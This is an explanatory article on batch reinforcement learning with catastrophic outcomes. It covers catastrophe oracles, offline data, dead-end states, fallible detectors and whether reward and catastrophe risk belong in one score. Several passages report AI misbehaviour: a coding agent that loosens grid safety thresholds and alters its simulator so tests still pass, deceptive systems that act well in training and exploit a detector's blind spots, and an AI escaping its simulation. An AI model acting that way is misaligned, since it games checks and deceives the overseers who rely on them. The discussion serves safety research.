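# Batch reinforcement learning with catastrophic outcomes: test-time reward and catastrophe probability

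## Training on past episodes and scoring on new ones

In batch reinforcement learning with catastrophic outcomes, an agent learns from a given set of training episodes and is then tested on new ones. Catastrophes in the training episodes do not count against it. Its designers measure the reward it earns on the new episodes and the probability that it causes a catastrophe. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, stated the problem in this form in 2016. He gave it only a few sentences, as a variant of a model in which the agent works while it learns. Most of the relevant results come from work on other problems, such as learning from hospital records or estimating how often a simulated car crashes.

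### Agents, episodes and rewards

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for tasks that require a series of decisions. The *agent* makes the decisions, and the *environment* is everything it acts on. At each step the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then produces a new observation and a number, the *reward*, which measures how well things are going by the designers' standards. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) gives a medical example in which the observation is a patient's vital signs and the action is a choice of treatment. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed. The rule may involve chance ("turn left 70% of the time"). Learning means changing the policy to increase the expected reward.

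Many tasks are divided into separate runs, called *episodes*. A delivery robot, for example, goes out, returns to the depot and starts again. Episodes can differ in length. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a conversation with a chatbot, whose length depends on both the chatbot and the user. A *transcript* is the record of what the agent observed and did in one episode. Much of the literature calls this a trajectory and often includes the rewards.

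How likely a given transcript is depends on the policy and the environment together. Write τ for the transcript, π for the policy, s for the situation (or "state") at each step and a for the action. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the standard formula, which for the first steps of an episode reads:

P(τ | π) = d(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · T(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · T(s₂|s₁, a₁) · …

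Here d(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, each π term is the probability that the policy picks the recorded action, and each T term is the probability that the environment then moves to the recorded next state. The designers choose only the π terms, but changing those is enough to change which transcripts are common and which are rare. A new policy can therefore run into situations that the old one never met, even though the environment is the same. This causes much of the difficulty in learning from past episodes.

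### A model with catastrophes in it

Christiano's model is mostly the same but uses a simpler reward. Each episode produces a transcript and a single reward r between 0 and 1. Supervised learning, where a system learns to give the right answer to an input, is the special case in which every transcript has one input and one answer.

He adds to this the *catastrophe*, an outcome so bad that it must not happen even once in real use. His example is a self-driving car that speeds up to 65 miles per hour on a residential street and hits a pedestrian. During training there is a *catastrophe oracle*, a person or system that can look at a transcript and judge whether it is catastrophic. For a simple agent, the oracle could be a quality analyst who reads transcripts, but it is harder to say who could fill the role for a very capable one.

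Designers can show the oracle any sequence of observations and actions, including one that no real episode produced, so they can train an agent to avoid catastrophes before it has acted in the world. Nobody can consult the oracle once the agent is deployed, so the agent must already have learned what it needs to know. For example, nobody can stop a car in mid-turn to ask an analyst whether the turn would be a catastrophe.

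With these pieces, two numbers describe a policy. Let c(τ) be 1 if the transcript is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. Then:

- test-time reward = the average of r over new episodes that the policy produces
- catastrophe probability = the average of c(τ) over the same episodes

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, define a trained agent's failure probability as the mean of a 0-or-1 failure indicator. Test-time reward and catastrophe probability are less similar than they look, even though both are averages over the same episodes.

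The usual goal in reinforcement learning is to earn as much reward as the best policy in some class. Christiano sets a slightly weaker goal, which is to do as well as the best policy among those in the class that never make a catastrophic decision. The agent does not have to match a policy that earns more reward by occasionally risking a catastrophe.

This goal makes sense only if the class contains some policies that never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. Christiano makes this strong assumption. If the environment could do anything and the oracle's verdict depended only on the outcome, every policy would end in disaster in some environment, and none would qualify. So the verdict has to depend partly on what the agent decided, and on whether a designer could fairly expect it to handle the observations it received.

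### Scoring during learning and scoring afterwards

In Christiano's main version, which is *online*, the agent earns its reward while it learns. If a catastrophe occurs in any real episode, the run ends and the algorithm has failed. The algorithm is scored on its probability of failure and on the total reward it collects over all real episodes if it doesn't fail.

In the *batch* version, the learner first gets a large number of training episodes. Neither catastrophes nor ordinary mistakes in these episodes count against the learner, which is scored only on new episodes.

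The online version's catastrophe probability also covers the agent's whole lifetime, while the batch version's, as used here, covers one test episode. A policy with a catastrophe probability of only 1/1000 per episode has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of at least one catastrophe over 1,000 independent episodes.

The study of *bandits* offers a close parallel. These are the simplest problems in reinforcement learning, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average payoffs. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, compare two measures of the learner's performance. *Cumulative regret* adds up everything the learner lost by picking worse options. *Simple regret* counts only the shortfall of the option it recommends at the end. They point out that in a trial of treatments for a severe disease, the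 patients in the trial are the ones who need the cure, so cumulative regret is the right measure. Simple regret suits a firm that tests skin creams in the laboratory, because only the cream it finally sells matters.

One might expect a learner that does well by cumulative regret to do well by simple regret too. Bubeck and colleagues prove that the two goals pull apart. Take any strategy whose cumulative regret after n rounds stays below a constant times some function ε(n), whatever the payoffs. Then, for any set of at least three options of a simple win-or-lose kind (with distinct chances of winning, none equal to 1), there is an ordering of the options under which the expected simple regret is at least

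(Δ/2) · e^(−D·ε(n))

where Δ is the gap between the best option and the next best, and D is a constant. The smaller the losses along the way, the higher this floor. The best bandit algorithms hold cumulative regret to about the logarithm of n, and the price is that their simple regret falls only polynomially in n. A learner that just tries every option equally often gets a simple regret that falls exponentially. The reason is not mysterious: a learner that avoids bad-looking options collects little data on them, and some of them may only have looked bad. (The theorem is about the long run. With few or moderately many rounds, the cautious strategies can still come out ahead.)

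The theorem concerns lost reward and doesn't cover catastrophes, but the same mechanism seems to apply to them. An agent that must never crash while learning will gather little evidence about where crashes happen. A training phase in which crashes do no harm removes this problem, provided the agent can crash there and learn from it.

Scoring the final policy separately has remained a standard choice. *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) does so because fixed experimental periods are common in practice and regret during them is not a concern. Steier contrasts cumulative regret with a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy the algorithm delivers after a stated number of episodes is within ε of the best possible. This kind of guarantee suits the batch setting, but in its usual form it covers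 only reward, so catastrophes need a separate guarantee.

### What "batch" can mean

Christiano puts few limits on his batch learner's *training phase*. The designers can query the oracle as often as their resources allow, and they can run the agent in made-up environments to see what it does. *Online Learning 2*, a post about an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, applies the same structure to a bandit problem. The learner may pick catastrophic options and see the consequences during an exploration phase, because the choices take place in simulation or because human overseers merely evaluate them. It must then settle on an option for the deployment phase that almost always avoids catastrophe. The post warns that the two phases may be hard to keep apart, since an AI system that escaped its simulation would make its training mistakes in the real world.

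Most of the reinforcement learning literature uses "batch" in a much narrower sense, in which the learner gets only a fixed log of past episodes. It cannot try actions or ask for more data. According to RL Theory, a set of university lecture notes, the defining condition is that the learning algorithm has no control over how the data came about. Researchers usually work under this restriction because trial and error would be too dangerous or too expensive. A robot cannot crash thousands of times to learn, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes, and a medical system cannot try out arbitrary treatments. But hospitals already have the treatment histories of past patients, and a learner can start from those.

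The terms for the narrower sense have caused some confusion. RL Theory notes that the phrase "batch-mode" appears in a 1999 workshop paper by Wang and Dietterich, and credits Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel with one of the first papers to promote the approach, in 2005. In 2012, Lange and colleagues distinguished "pure" from "growing" batch learning, because in machine learning a "batch" is also a portion of data that an algorithm processes before it fetches the next one. Levine and colleagues instead used "offline reinforcement learning", which is now the common name. Some learners fall between batch and online learning because they can change how they collect data a few times. According to RL Theory, a number of changes that grows with the logarithm of the sample size is usually enough to get the full power of online learning.

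The difference between a training phase and a fixed log is large for catastrophes. Suppose a designer wants to know what the robot would do if it met a child on the path, and what would happen next. A designer with a simulator and an oracle can stage the scene and observe the result, but one with a fixed log can only search for a similar episode, and there may be none. Levine and colleagues see such "what if" questions as the core of the offline problem, because a policy that improves on the logged behaviour must at some point act differently from it. An oracle can still help a little with a fixed log, because a reviewer can mark the catastrophic episodes in stored transcripts, but this adds no new episodes.

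### What "no penalty" can mean

When Christiano writes that the batch version has no penalty for catastrophes in training, he means that they don't lower the algorithm's final score. The learner can still get a training signal from them. His own proposal searches for situations in which the agent produces a catastrophic transcript and adds that transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, which is lower than any reward an ordinary episode can give.

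The same words could also mean that the *reward signal* contains no penalty, so that a catastrophic episode can earn as much reward as any other. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments for this different problem. In each environment, the agent sees a reward function, but the researchers judge it by a hidden performance function. In one environment, a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent sees +50 for reaching the goal and −1 for every step. The performance function also subtracts 10 if the box ends up in a corner, where it can't be retrieved, and 5 if it ends up against a wall. The shortest path pushes the box into a position from which it can't be returned, and the visible reward has no penalty for this.

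Leike and colleagues call it a *specification problem* when the visible reward and the hidden function differ, and a *robustness problem* when they agree. The two standard learning agents they tested became quite good at earning the visible reward but scored badly on the hidden function wherever the two differed. They grant the objection that this is unfair, since the agent cannot see the function it is judged by, but answer that designers are likely to leave things out of the reward in real, safety-critical uses as well.

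More recent work has tested language-model agents in the same environments. In one task from *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an item on the way to the goal gives a reward of +5, then makes 90% of the agent's later actions random. The hidden function subtracts the 5. The description given to the agent calls the object an "item" and does not mention the randomness. The agents have to work out what is dangerous from experience and, according to the title, from one-bit danger signals.

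So whether a learner can be expected to avoid catastrophes depends much more on the information it gets than on the scoring rule. Every row below uses the same scoring rule, which does not count catastrophes during training.

| Case | Episodes the learner can draw on | What it can know about catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Training phase with an oracle (Christiano's batch version) | Real, simulated and invented ones | Whether any transcript shown to the oracle is catastrophic; the designers can attach a reward of −1 |
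| Training phase with a hidden penalty (the visible reward in the gridworlds of Leike and colleagues) | Any that its own actions produce | Nothing from the reward |
| Fixed log with catastrophes marked | Only the stored ones | Which stored episodes were catastrophic |
| Fixed log with rewards only | Only the stored ones | Nothing, unless catastrophes happen to lower the reward |

### A robot with two routes

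Suppose a robot carries goods across a site by one of two routes. The slow route gives a reward of 0.8 and has no risk. The fast route gives 1.0, but on one trip in a thousand the robot runs someone over. The robot receives 1.0 even on those trips, so the reward signal contains no penalty for the catastrophe. The learner does not know the 1/1000 probability.

The agent has a log of 10,000 past episodes, each recording the route, the reward and whether a catastrophe occurred. It cannot make further trips before its designers score it. The third row of the table covers this case.

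| Route | Reward | Episodes in the log | Catastrophes in the log | True catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.8 | 9,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast | 1.0 | 100 | 0 | 1/1000 |

A log of 100 fast trips, each with a 1/1000 risk of catastrophe, will contain no catastrophes about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905).

A policy in this example is defined by one number, q, the probability of taking the fast route. Its test-time reward is 0.8 + 0.2q and its catastrophe probability is q/1000. The *behaviour policy*, which produced the log, had q = 0.01, so it earned 0.802 per episode on average and had a catastrophe probability of 1 in 100,000. A learner that used only the logged rewards would choose q = 1, which earns 1.0 but has a hundred times the behaviour policy's catastrophe probability. The right choice by Christiano's standard is q = 0, with a reward of 0.8, because only the slow route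 never leads to a catastrophe.

The behaviour policy chose the fast route at random, with a probability of 0.01 that the learner knows, and independently of the conditions on the day. RL Theory gives an example of what can go wrong otherwise. One of two actions yields a reward of 1 on 90% of occasions and the other on 10%, and a hidden variable determines which action will be rewarded each time. If whoever collected the data could see that variable and always picked the action that would be rewarded, then every logged reward is 1 for both actions, and no amount of such data will reveal which action is better.

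The robot's log would have the same flaw if a human operator had sent the robot down the fast route only when it was clear. A hundred safe trips would then show that the route is safe when empty, but not whether it is safe when busy. Because the route was actually chosen at random, the 100 fast trips are a fair sample of fast trips in general, at least under the conditions that held while the log was being recorded. But the sample is small, and a policy that always takes the fast route would take it 100 times as often as the robot did in the log.

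## What counts as a catastrophe, and who decides

The robot's log was easy to classify because running someone over is plainly a catastrophe. Other transcripts require more judgement, and that judgement affects the score because a stricter catastrophe oracle gives the same policy a higher catastrophe probability.

### Two conditions

*Learning with catastrophes*, which Paul Christiano wrote in 2016 and reposted on the forum LessWrong in 2019, gives two conditions that a transcript should meet before the oracle marks it catastrophic. The agent must have made a catastrophically bad decision, and its observations must be plausible, meaning that the designers have a right to expect the agent to handle them. Christiano offers these conditions as an intuition and does not formalize them.

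Suppose a self-driving car is doing 20 mph when someone steps out from behind a parked van two metres ahead. The car brakes at once but still hits them. The outcome is terrible, but the oracle should not mark the transcript as catastrophic, because the car made no catastrophic decision. At 65 mph, braking would also fail to prevent the collision, but that transcript would include the earlier decision to speed up. The oracle therefore has to read the whole transcript, not just the seconds before the impact.

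The plausibility condition matters mostly for invented episodes. Suppose a simulator produces a street where pedestrians materialise under the wheels whenever the car signals left. Signalling is harmless on any real street, and nobody has a right to expect a car to cope with this one. If the oracle marked such transcripts anyway, training would teach the car not to signal. (Plausible does not mean common. A child in a dinosaur costume on a motorway is a rare sight, and the car should still stop.)

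The conditions limit what the oracle may mark but don't fully determine what it should mark. Suppose the car speeds up to 65 mph on a residential street and meets nobody. The decision was awful even though the observations were ordinary, but Christiano defines a catastrophe as an event, and none occurred. If one such drive in fifty hits someone, an oracle that marks the decision will report 50 times as many catastrophes as one that marks only collisions. The robot's fast route has the same ambiguity. The 1/1000 figure is the collision rate, but an oracle that treated the gamble itself as unacceptable would mark every fast trip.

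Harm that builds up slowly is harder still. *Low stakes alignment*, a separate post by Christiano, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and only about average behaviour over a long time. He formalises this with ρ, a bound on how much utility a single decision can gain or lose, and k, the delay before designers can retrain the system on what has happened. Over T decisions, the goal is a total utility within about ρk√T of what an aligned system would achieve. Meeting this goal is useful only if ρk, the damage the system can do before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. A catastrophic decision would be one that makes ρ enormous.

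But Christiano also describes a world where no single decision matters much and things still go badly wrong, in a thousand tiny pieces that humans cannot understand. An oracle looking for one catastrophically bad decision would approve every piece. If each piece is its own episode, no single transcript contains the whole harm. He says in the same post that he doesn't quite know how to formulate catastrophes, which is why he prefers to start with the low-stakes problem.

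A definition of catastrophe must also settle how bad an outcome has to be. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* defines catastrophic behaviour much as Christiano did, as behaviour that must never occur in the real world. But a footnote classes a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable rather than catastrophic, and gives the destruction of all life on Earth as a real catastrophe. The texts do not flatly contradict each other, since Christiano's car was also speeding through a residential area, but the bar seems to have risen. A reasonable test is whether the designers would refuse to accept the outcome. If they would release a car knowing that it will hit someone every few years, they accept collisions, however grave, and "catastrophe" should be kept for something worse. A higher bar also makes catastrophes rarer and so harder to measure.

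### Does a safe policy exist?

In a comment on the 2019 repost, Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, called Christiano's assumption that a catastrophe-free policy exists "somewhat strong". The assumption is a problem when the environment can do anything computable and the oracle evaluates only outcomes, meaning the agent's observations. For any observations that the oracle would label catastrophic, some environment produces them no matter what the agent does.

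Shah thought the problem could be solved either by limiting what the environment can do or by having the oracle judge the agent's actions as well as the outcome. He asked which one Christiano had in mind, but none of the nine comments under the post is by Christiano.

Limiting the environment does not always help. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012) study planning problems where the environment's probabilities are known. Some of these problems have a policy that is certain to reach the goal from the starting point, but in others every policy risks failure. Their example of the second kind is climbing Mount Everest, where every route could be lethal. If death has infinite cost, every policy has infinite expected cost, so expected cost cannot rank them. Kolobov and colleagues instead find the policies with the lowest probability of failure and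 choose the least costly of those. If any risk of death counts as catastrophic, the climbers could meet Christiano's standard only by not attempting the ascent.

A commenter called rmoehn replied to Shah that Christiano had already chosen to judge actions, since his oracle is shown them and one of his two conditions is a bad decision. Shah said he knew this and wanted to know how such an oracle would work in practice. He suspected it would amount to checking whether the actions would *knowably* cause something bad. The training would then target only foreseeable catastrophes, though the promise in the post was to avoid them all.

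One reason for the narrower aim, as rmoehn pointed out, is that an agent that had to prevent every catastrophe would spend much of its effort predicting disasters and building defences, and would neglect its real task. The two agreed that the oracle must decide whether to hold the agent accountable, and that the post should have flagged this. Shah's point seems right, and it affects how to read the results. With an oracle of this kind, a low catastrophe probability means few *blameworthy* catastrophes, so someone who wants to know how many people the car will hit needs to count collisions as well.

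Shah also wondered whether designers need to aim at avoiding catastrophes at all. A *corrigible* agent is, roughly, one that lets its overseers correct it and helps them stay in control. He thought that even a corrigible agent of low capability would know enough to avoid catastrophic behaviour in practice, so corrigibility alone might be enough if learning from catastrophes proved too hard or too costly. Wei Dai, another commenter, answered that designers may need this learning to get a corrigible agent. Without it, they could end up with an agent that looks corrigible on the training episodes but pursues some unintended goal once deployed. Shah agreed. Neither had experimental evidence, but Dai's argument is hard to refute, because good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good behaviour in situations that training left out.

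### Low reward, accumulating cost and dead ends

A robot that delivers a parcel to the wrong address earns a low reward but harms nobody. People can weigh a low reward against other things. Kolobov and colleagues imagine someone with a ticket for a concert in another city, who can hire a business jet or take a much cheaper flight with a risky connection. Missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, so the cheaper flight is the sensible choice. People should not make this kind of trade-off with a catastrophe as Christiano defines it.

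An agent's reward can also be high while a catastrophe is becoming more likely. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, so outages fall, and then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Its reward is excellent, but the risk of a huge blackout has grown. Under Christiano's conditions, the oracle could object to the loosened thresholds before any blackout, provided it understood the change.

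Marklund and colleagues use the word differently, calling performance catastrophic when a policy's expected value, by the designer's true preferences, falls below a safety threshold. The threshold is at most what the best policy could achieve with no knowledge of the environment or of those preferences. This definition suits an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal, but it can miss rare disasters because it applies to an average. On their scale from −1 to 1, a policy that scores 0.8 except in one episode in a million, where it scores −1, has an expected value of 0.7999982.

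Some costs build up over an episode, such as wear on a robot's tyres. Twice the wear is about twice as bad, and it makes sense to set a budget for it. A catastrophe either happens in a transcript or it doesn't. Researchers can still treat its probability as an expected cost and set a budget for it, but a budget of 0.01 would permit a catastrophe in one episode in a hundred, which is hard to justify for an event that must not happen even once.

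*Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) defines a *dead-end state* as one in which a bad outcome has not yet happened but is certain whatever the agent does next. The main example is an intensive-care patient who is still alive but will die under every possible sequence of treatments. The paper also introduces a small grid world called Life-Gate, where an agent that enters the dead-end region may move around for a random number of steps before it reaches a "death gate", though none of its moves can save it.

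The definition is easy to write down. For each state s, let

m(s) = the lowest catastrophe probability that any policy can achieve from s onwards

A dead-end state has m(s) = 1 but is not yet a catastrophe. If m(s) = 0, some policy can avoid catastrophe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) uses this idea to define safe states, each of which has at least one action that leads to another safe state. When m(s) is between 0 and 1, the outcome depends on both luck and the agent's choices. Estimating m(s) from logged data is a separate problem, which Fatemi and colleagues also address.

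m(s) covers *every* policy. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) also defines dead ends for a single policy, as the starting states from which that policy has no chance of reaching the goal. A car 50 metres from an occupied crossing will crash under a policy that never brakes, but it is not in a dead-end state, because another policy would stop. Planning papers of this kind also count any state from which the goal can't be reached as a dead end, so a robot stuck in a ditch is in one even if it has hurt nobody.

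Dead-end states help to locate the catastrophic decision in the earlier example. The speeding car's last-moment braking could not have saved anyone, so the oracle should object to the earlier decision that made the crash unavoidable. Dead-end states can also mislead anyone who counts only outcomes. If testers stop each simulated drive after 60 seconds, a car that is one second from an unavoidable crash counts as safe.

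### A fallible oracle

A human reviewer is enough only for weak AI systems. A powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks inoffensive to a human, so for such systems Christiano wants the oracle to be a team of humans and AI that is more competent than the agent. The team would also need a solution to the "informed oversight" problem, which is roughly how an overseer can learn enough about an agent's action to judge it.

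The Alignment Research Center's default plan is more modest: a weaker AI system that the designers trust examines what the stronger one proposes. To make up for its weakness, the trusted system gets more time to think, the chance to question the stronger system and check the answers for inconsistencies, and separate experiments to test the stronger system's claims. It can also flag anything it doesn't understand. Such a detector will miss some catastrophes and raise some false alarms, and these errors distort the measured catastrophe probability in different ways.

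Let p be the true catastrophe probability, s the share of catastrophes that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless episodes that it wrongly flags. The detector then flags this share of all episodes:

measured rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

Suppose the detector catches half of all catastrophes and wrongly flags one harmless episode in 10,000, and the policy's true catastrophe probability is one in a million. In a million test episodes, the detector will flag, on average, 0.5 real catastrophes and about 100 harmless episodes. The measured rate is then about 100.5 in a million, which is roughly a hundred times too high, and only about one flag in 200 is a real catastrophe.

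| True catastrophes per million episodes | Flags per million episodes | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% |
| 1 | 100.5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 150 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 83% |

Misses alone would matter little here, since they would only halve the measured rate, to 0.5 in a million. False alarms make the measurement almost useless because their number hardly changes from one policy to another. A policy with a hundred times the risk gets only about one and a half times as many flags.

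In principle, anyone who knows s and f can work backwards:

p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

But the tester has to know f extremely precisely. If the tester believes f is 1.01 in 10,000 when it is really 1.00 in 10,000, the estimate of p is negative. Even with f known exactly, it would take about 1.6 billion episodes for the extra flags from real catastrophes to exceed two standard deviations of the random variation in the total.

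A better remedy is to have someone reliable read the flagged transcripts, which number only about 100 per million. This removes the false alarms, and doubling the remaining count corrects for the missed catastrophes. It doesn't identify the missed catastrophes, which are among the other 999,900 transcripts.

The doubling works only if "catches half" means that each catastrophe has an even chance of detection. If the detector instead catches every collision and no poisoning, a policy that poisons people gets the same measured rate as a harmless one. The Alignment Research Center worries about a deliberate version of this problem. It argues that a detector with a low but real chance of noticing each catastrophic action could still tell a benign system from a *deceptive* one, which behaves well in training so that it can cause harm later. But if some catastrophic actions are completely invisible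 to the detector, and the deceptive system knows which, it can take only those and still look benign. False alarms can also hide such a system if they are more common than its slips during training.

The detector's catch rate may also fall if the designers train the agent on the detector's verdicts, because the agent learns to avoid whatever the detector flags. The catastrophes that remain will tend to be the ones the detector misses, so a catch rate of one half before training could be far lower afterwards.

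## Why reward and catastrophe probability are scored separately

Even with a perfect oracle, designers have to decide whether to combine its judgments with the reward into one score. Christiano scores reward and catastrophe probability separately, and this choice can affect which policy is preferred.

### Two averages and a misleading third

Test-time reward is R(π) = E[r(τ)] and catastrophe probability is C(π) = E[c(τ)], where E is the average over the test episodes τ that a policy π produces.

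R includes whatever reward the agent earns in catastrophic episodes. In his online version, Christiano pairs the failure probability with something slightly different, the reward an algorithm collects if it doesn't fail. For a single test episode, the equivalent is

R₀(π) = E[r(τ) | c(τ) = 0]

which averages over the harmless episodes only. If R₁ is the average reward in catastrophic episodes, then

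R = (1 − C)·R₀ + C·R₁

Every reward lies between 0 and 1, so R and R₀ differ by at most C. Which one a tester uses hardly matters for a policy with a catastrophe probability of 1/1000, but it matters a great deal for a policy that often causes catastrophes.

Suppose an agent manages a company's money. A cautious policy earns a reward of 0.8 in every episode. A gambling policy stakes the whole company on one bet. If it wins, it earns 1. If it loses, it earns 0 and the company goes bankrupt, which the oracle marks as a catastrophe.

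| Policy | Reward given no catastrophe (R₀) | Test-time reward (R) | Catastrophe probability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Gamble with a 50% chance of winning | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gamble with a 1% chance of winning | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The conditional reward R₀ stays at 1.0 however bad the odds are, because the average excludes lost bets. A learner that maximised R₀ alone could even raise its score by turning its worst episodes into catastrophes. R₀ should therefore always be reported with the catastrophe probability C, as it is in Christiano's pair.

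R alone isn't enough either, since the delivery robot's test-time reward contains no trace of its collisions.

### The case against a single score

The obvious way to merge the two numbers is to subtract a penalty M for each catastrophe:

S(π) = R(π) − M·C(π)

For a robot that takes the fast route with probability q, the score is 0.8 + 0.2q − M·q/1000. Each fast trip adds 0.2 in reward and subtracts an expected penalty of M/1000. The fast route therefore scores higher than the slow route if M is below 200 and lower if M is above 200. At exactly 200, every value of q scores 0.8.

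The result therefore depends on M, and it is hard to say what M should be. With a penalty of 200, running one person over counts as exactly as bad as losing the time saved on 1,000 fast trips. Most people would say that penalty is far too low, but few could name the right figure. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) raise the same difficulty in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, using the example of a self-driving taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use.

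Christiano gives catastrophic transcripts a reward of −1, which would be too small as a penalty. It lowers the reward of a catastrophic fast trip from 1 to −1, equivalent to M = 2, so the fast route would still score 0.998. His proposal doesn't depend on that penalty, because the search for catastrophic transcripts continues until it finds no more.

Designers could also raise the penalty M until the agent behaves well, but M would then no longer express how bad a catastrophe is, and the value needed would depend on how likely one is. If the fast route's catastrophe probability were 1/10,000, M would have to exceed 2,000 to keep the robot off it. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon et al., 2019) points out that no simple relation connects such weights to the resulting behaviour, and that tuning them can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself.

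Transport planners put a price on each road death they prevent when they decide which junctions to rebuild, and one can object that catastrophes could be priced the same way. Pricing seems right for ordinary road deaths, but less convincing for catastrophes in Christiano's sense.

A large M also makes the score hard to measure. With M = 1,000, the fast route's true score is 0. A tester who runs 100 fast trips will usually see no catastrophe and calculate a score of 1.0, which puts the fast route above the slow one. With one catastrophe, the calculated score is −9, and no sample of 100 trips can give the true score. The tester needs about 100,000 trips to bring the standard error down to 0.1, while 25 trips would always be enough to measure the reward alone that precisely.

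Separate scoring doesn't make C any easier to estimate, though, because the relative error in C is the same as the relative error in M·C. It does give the tester a good estimate of R that one rare event can't swamp, and it lets the tester estimate C by other methods. This is a good reason to measure the two numbers separately, but it doesn't rule out weighing them against each other afterwards.

Reward and catastrophes also behave differently over a long deployment. The average reward settles close to R because good and bad days cancel out, but a good day does not cancel a catastrophe. If the episodes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in N episodes is

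1 − (1 − C)^N

The probability of at least one catastrophe in 10,000 fast trips is 1 − 0.999^10000, or about 0.99995. A fleet of 1,000 robots making ten trips each would reach that total in a day. To keep the chance of any catastrophe over those trips to 1%, the probability per trip would have to be about one in a million.

Robots that run the same software may not fail independently. Suppose there is a 1/1000 chance that the whole fleet has a fault that makes every trip catastrophic, and that otherwise no trip is. Each trip still has a catastrophe probability of 1/1000, and the expected number of catastrophes in 10,000 trips is still ten. But the chance of at least one catastrophe is only 1/1000, because the catastrophes all happen together. However the failures are related, the chance of at least one catastrophe in N trips is at least C and at most N·C. A designer who wants that chance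 below 1% can therefore aim for C below 0.01/N.

Accumulation is not by itself a reason to reject a single score, because total reward accumulates too. Over 10,000 trips, the fast route gains 2,000 in reward and causes ten catastrophes on average. With a penalty of 200 per catastrophe, the gain and the expected penalty cancel, as they do for one trip. Accumulation matters more to someone who thinks the first catastrophe is worse than any later one.

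Such a designer might replace M with a one-off penalty K for having any catastrophes at all, but this makes the fast route look better over many trips than over one. For a single trip, the fast route loses if K is above 200. For 10,000 trips, it loses only if K is above about 2,000, because the robot will almost certainly have a catastrophe but the penalty applies only once. With K = 1,000, the designer would reject the fast route for one trip but accept it for 10,000.

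### The case for a single score

Richard Sutton, a reinforcement learning researcher, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal. If he is right, a sufficiently negative reward for catastrophes makes a separate measure of their probability unnecessary.

The hypothesis has a serious theory behind it. Bowling and colleagues work out exactly what it requires, starting from the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave for rational preferences between gambles:

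- *Completeness*: for any two gambles, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: preferences do not run in circles.
- *Independence*: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as if maximising the average of a single number, called utility. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, about how preferences carry over from one step to the next, which allows a reward to depend on the latest step alone.

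Continuity gives designers a way to state the exchange rate, which answers the complaint that nobody can. Let A be a safe fast trip, B a slow trip and C a collision. The designer names the collision probability ε at which the fast route would be exactly as good as the slow one. The penalty is then M = 0.2/ε, so a designer who names one in a million has set M at 200,000. Many people will find this question easier than stating M directly. Even designers who refuse to answer reveal a bound on M when they choose a route. If they know that the fast route's risk is 1/1000 and still send the robot that way, they are acting as if M is at most 200.

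They could reply that *no* chance of a collision is small enough. Safety then has what philosophers call lexical priority, meaning that no amount of reward can make up for any extra risk. This violates the continuity axiom, because no mixture that includes a collision is as good as a slow trip.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that strict priority fails when outcomes are uncertain, because almost any action has some chance of almost any result. The example assumes the slow route is perfectly safe, but a real robot taking it might hit someone who falls off a ladder in front of it. Under strict priority, if staying in the depot is safer by even one part in a billion, the robot must stay there. Reward would then matter only between actions with exactly the same probability of catastrophe.

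The priority is pointless if it applies only when a catastrophe is certain, since almost nothing is certain. The natural compromise is to tolerate risks below some threshold t and forbid those above it. But two actions whose risks are each just below t can together exceed it, so the rule would allow either action alone but forbid doing both. Huemer's example is a court system that convicts only when the chance that the defendant is innocent is under a thousandth of t. Over millions of trials, it will almost certainly punish someone innocent.

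Adding up the risks of all the trials leads to other oddities. If every jury's risk counts towards one total, the standard of proof has to rise with each conviction. If each juror keeps a separate total, members of the same jury may need different standards of proof, depending on their past service. Similarly, if the risk limit applied to each company, a robot firm could double its permitted risk by splitting in two.

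Huemer recommends giving the worst outcomes a large but finite weight W and multiplying it by their probability, which is the same rule as M·C. Lexical priority still has defenders. *Moral priorities under risk* (2020) argues that such theories can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations, and *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities* proposes a decision-theoretic version of the precautionary principle for severe environmental harms.

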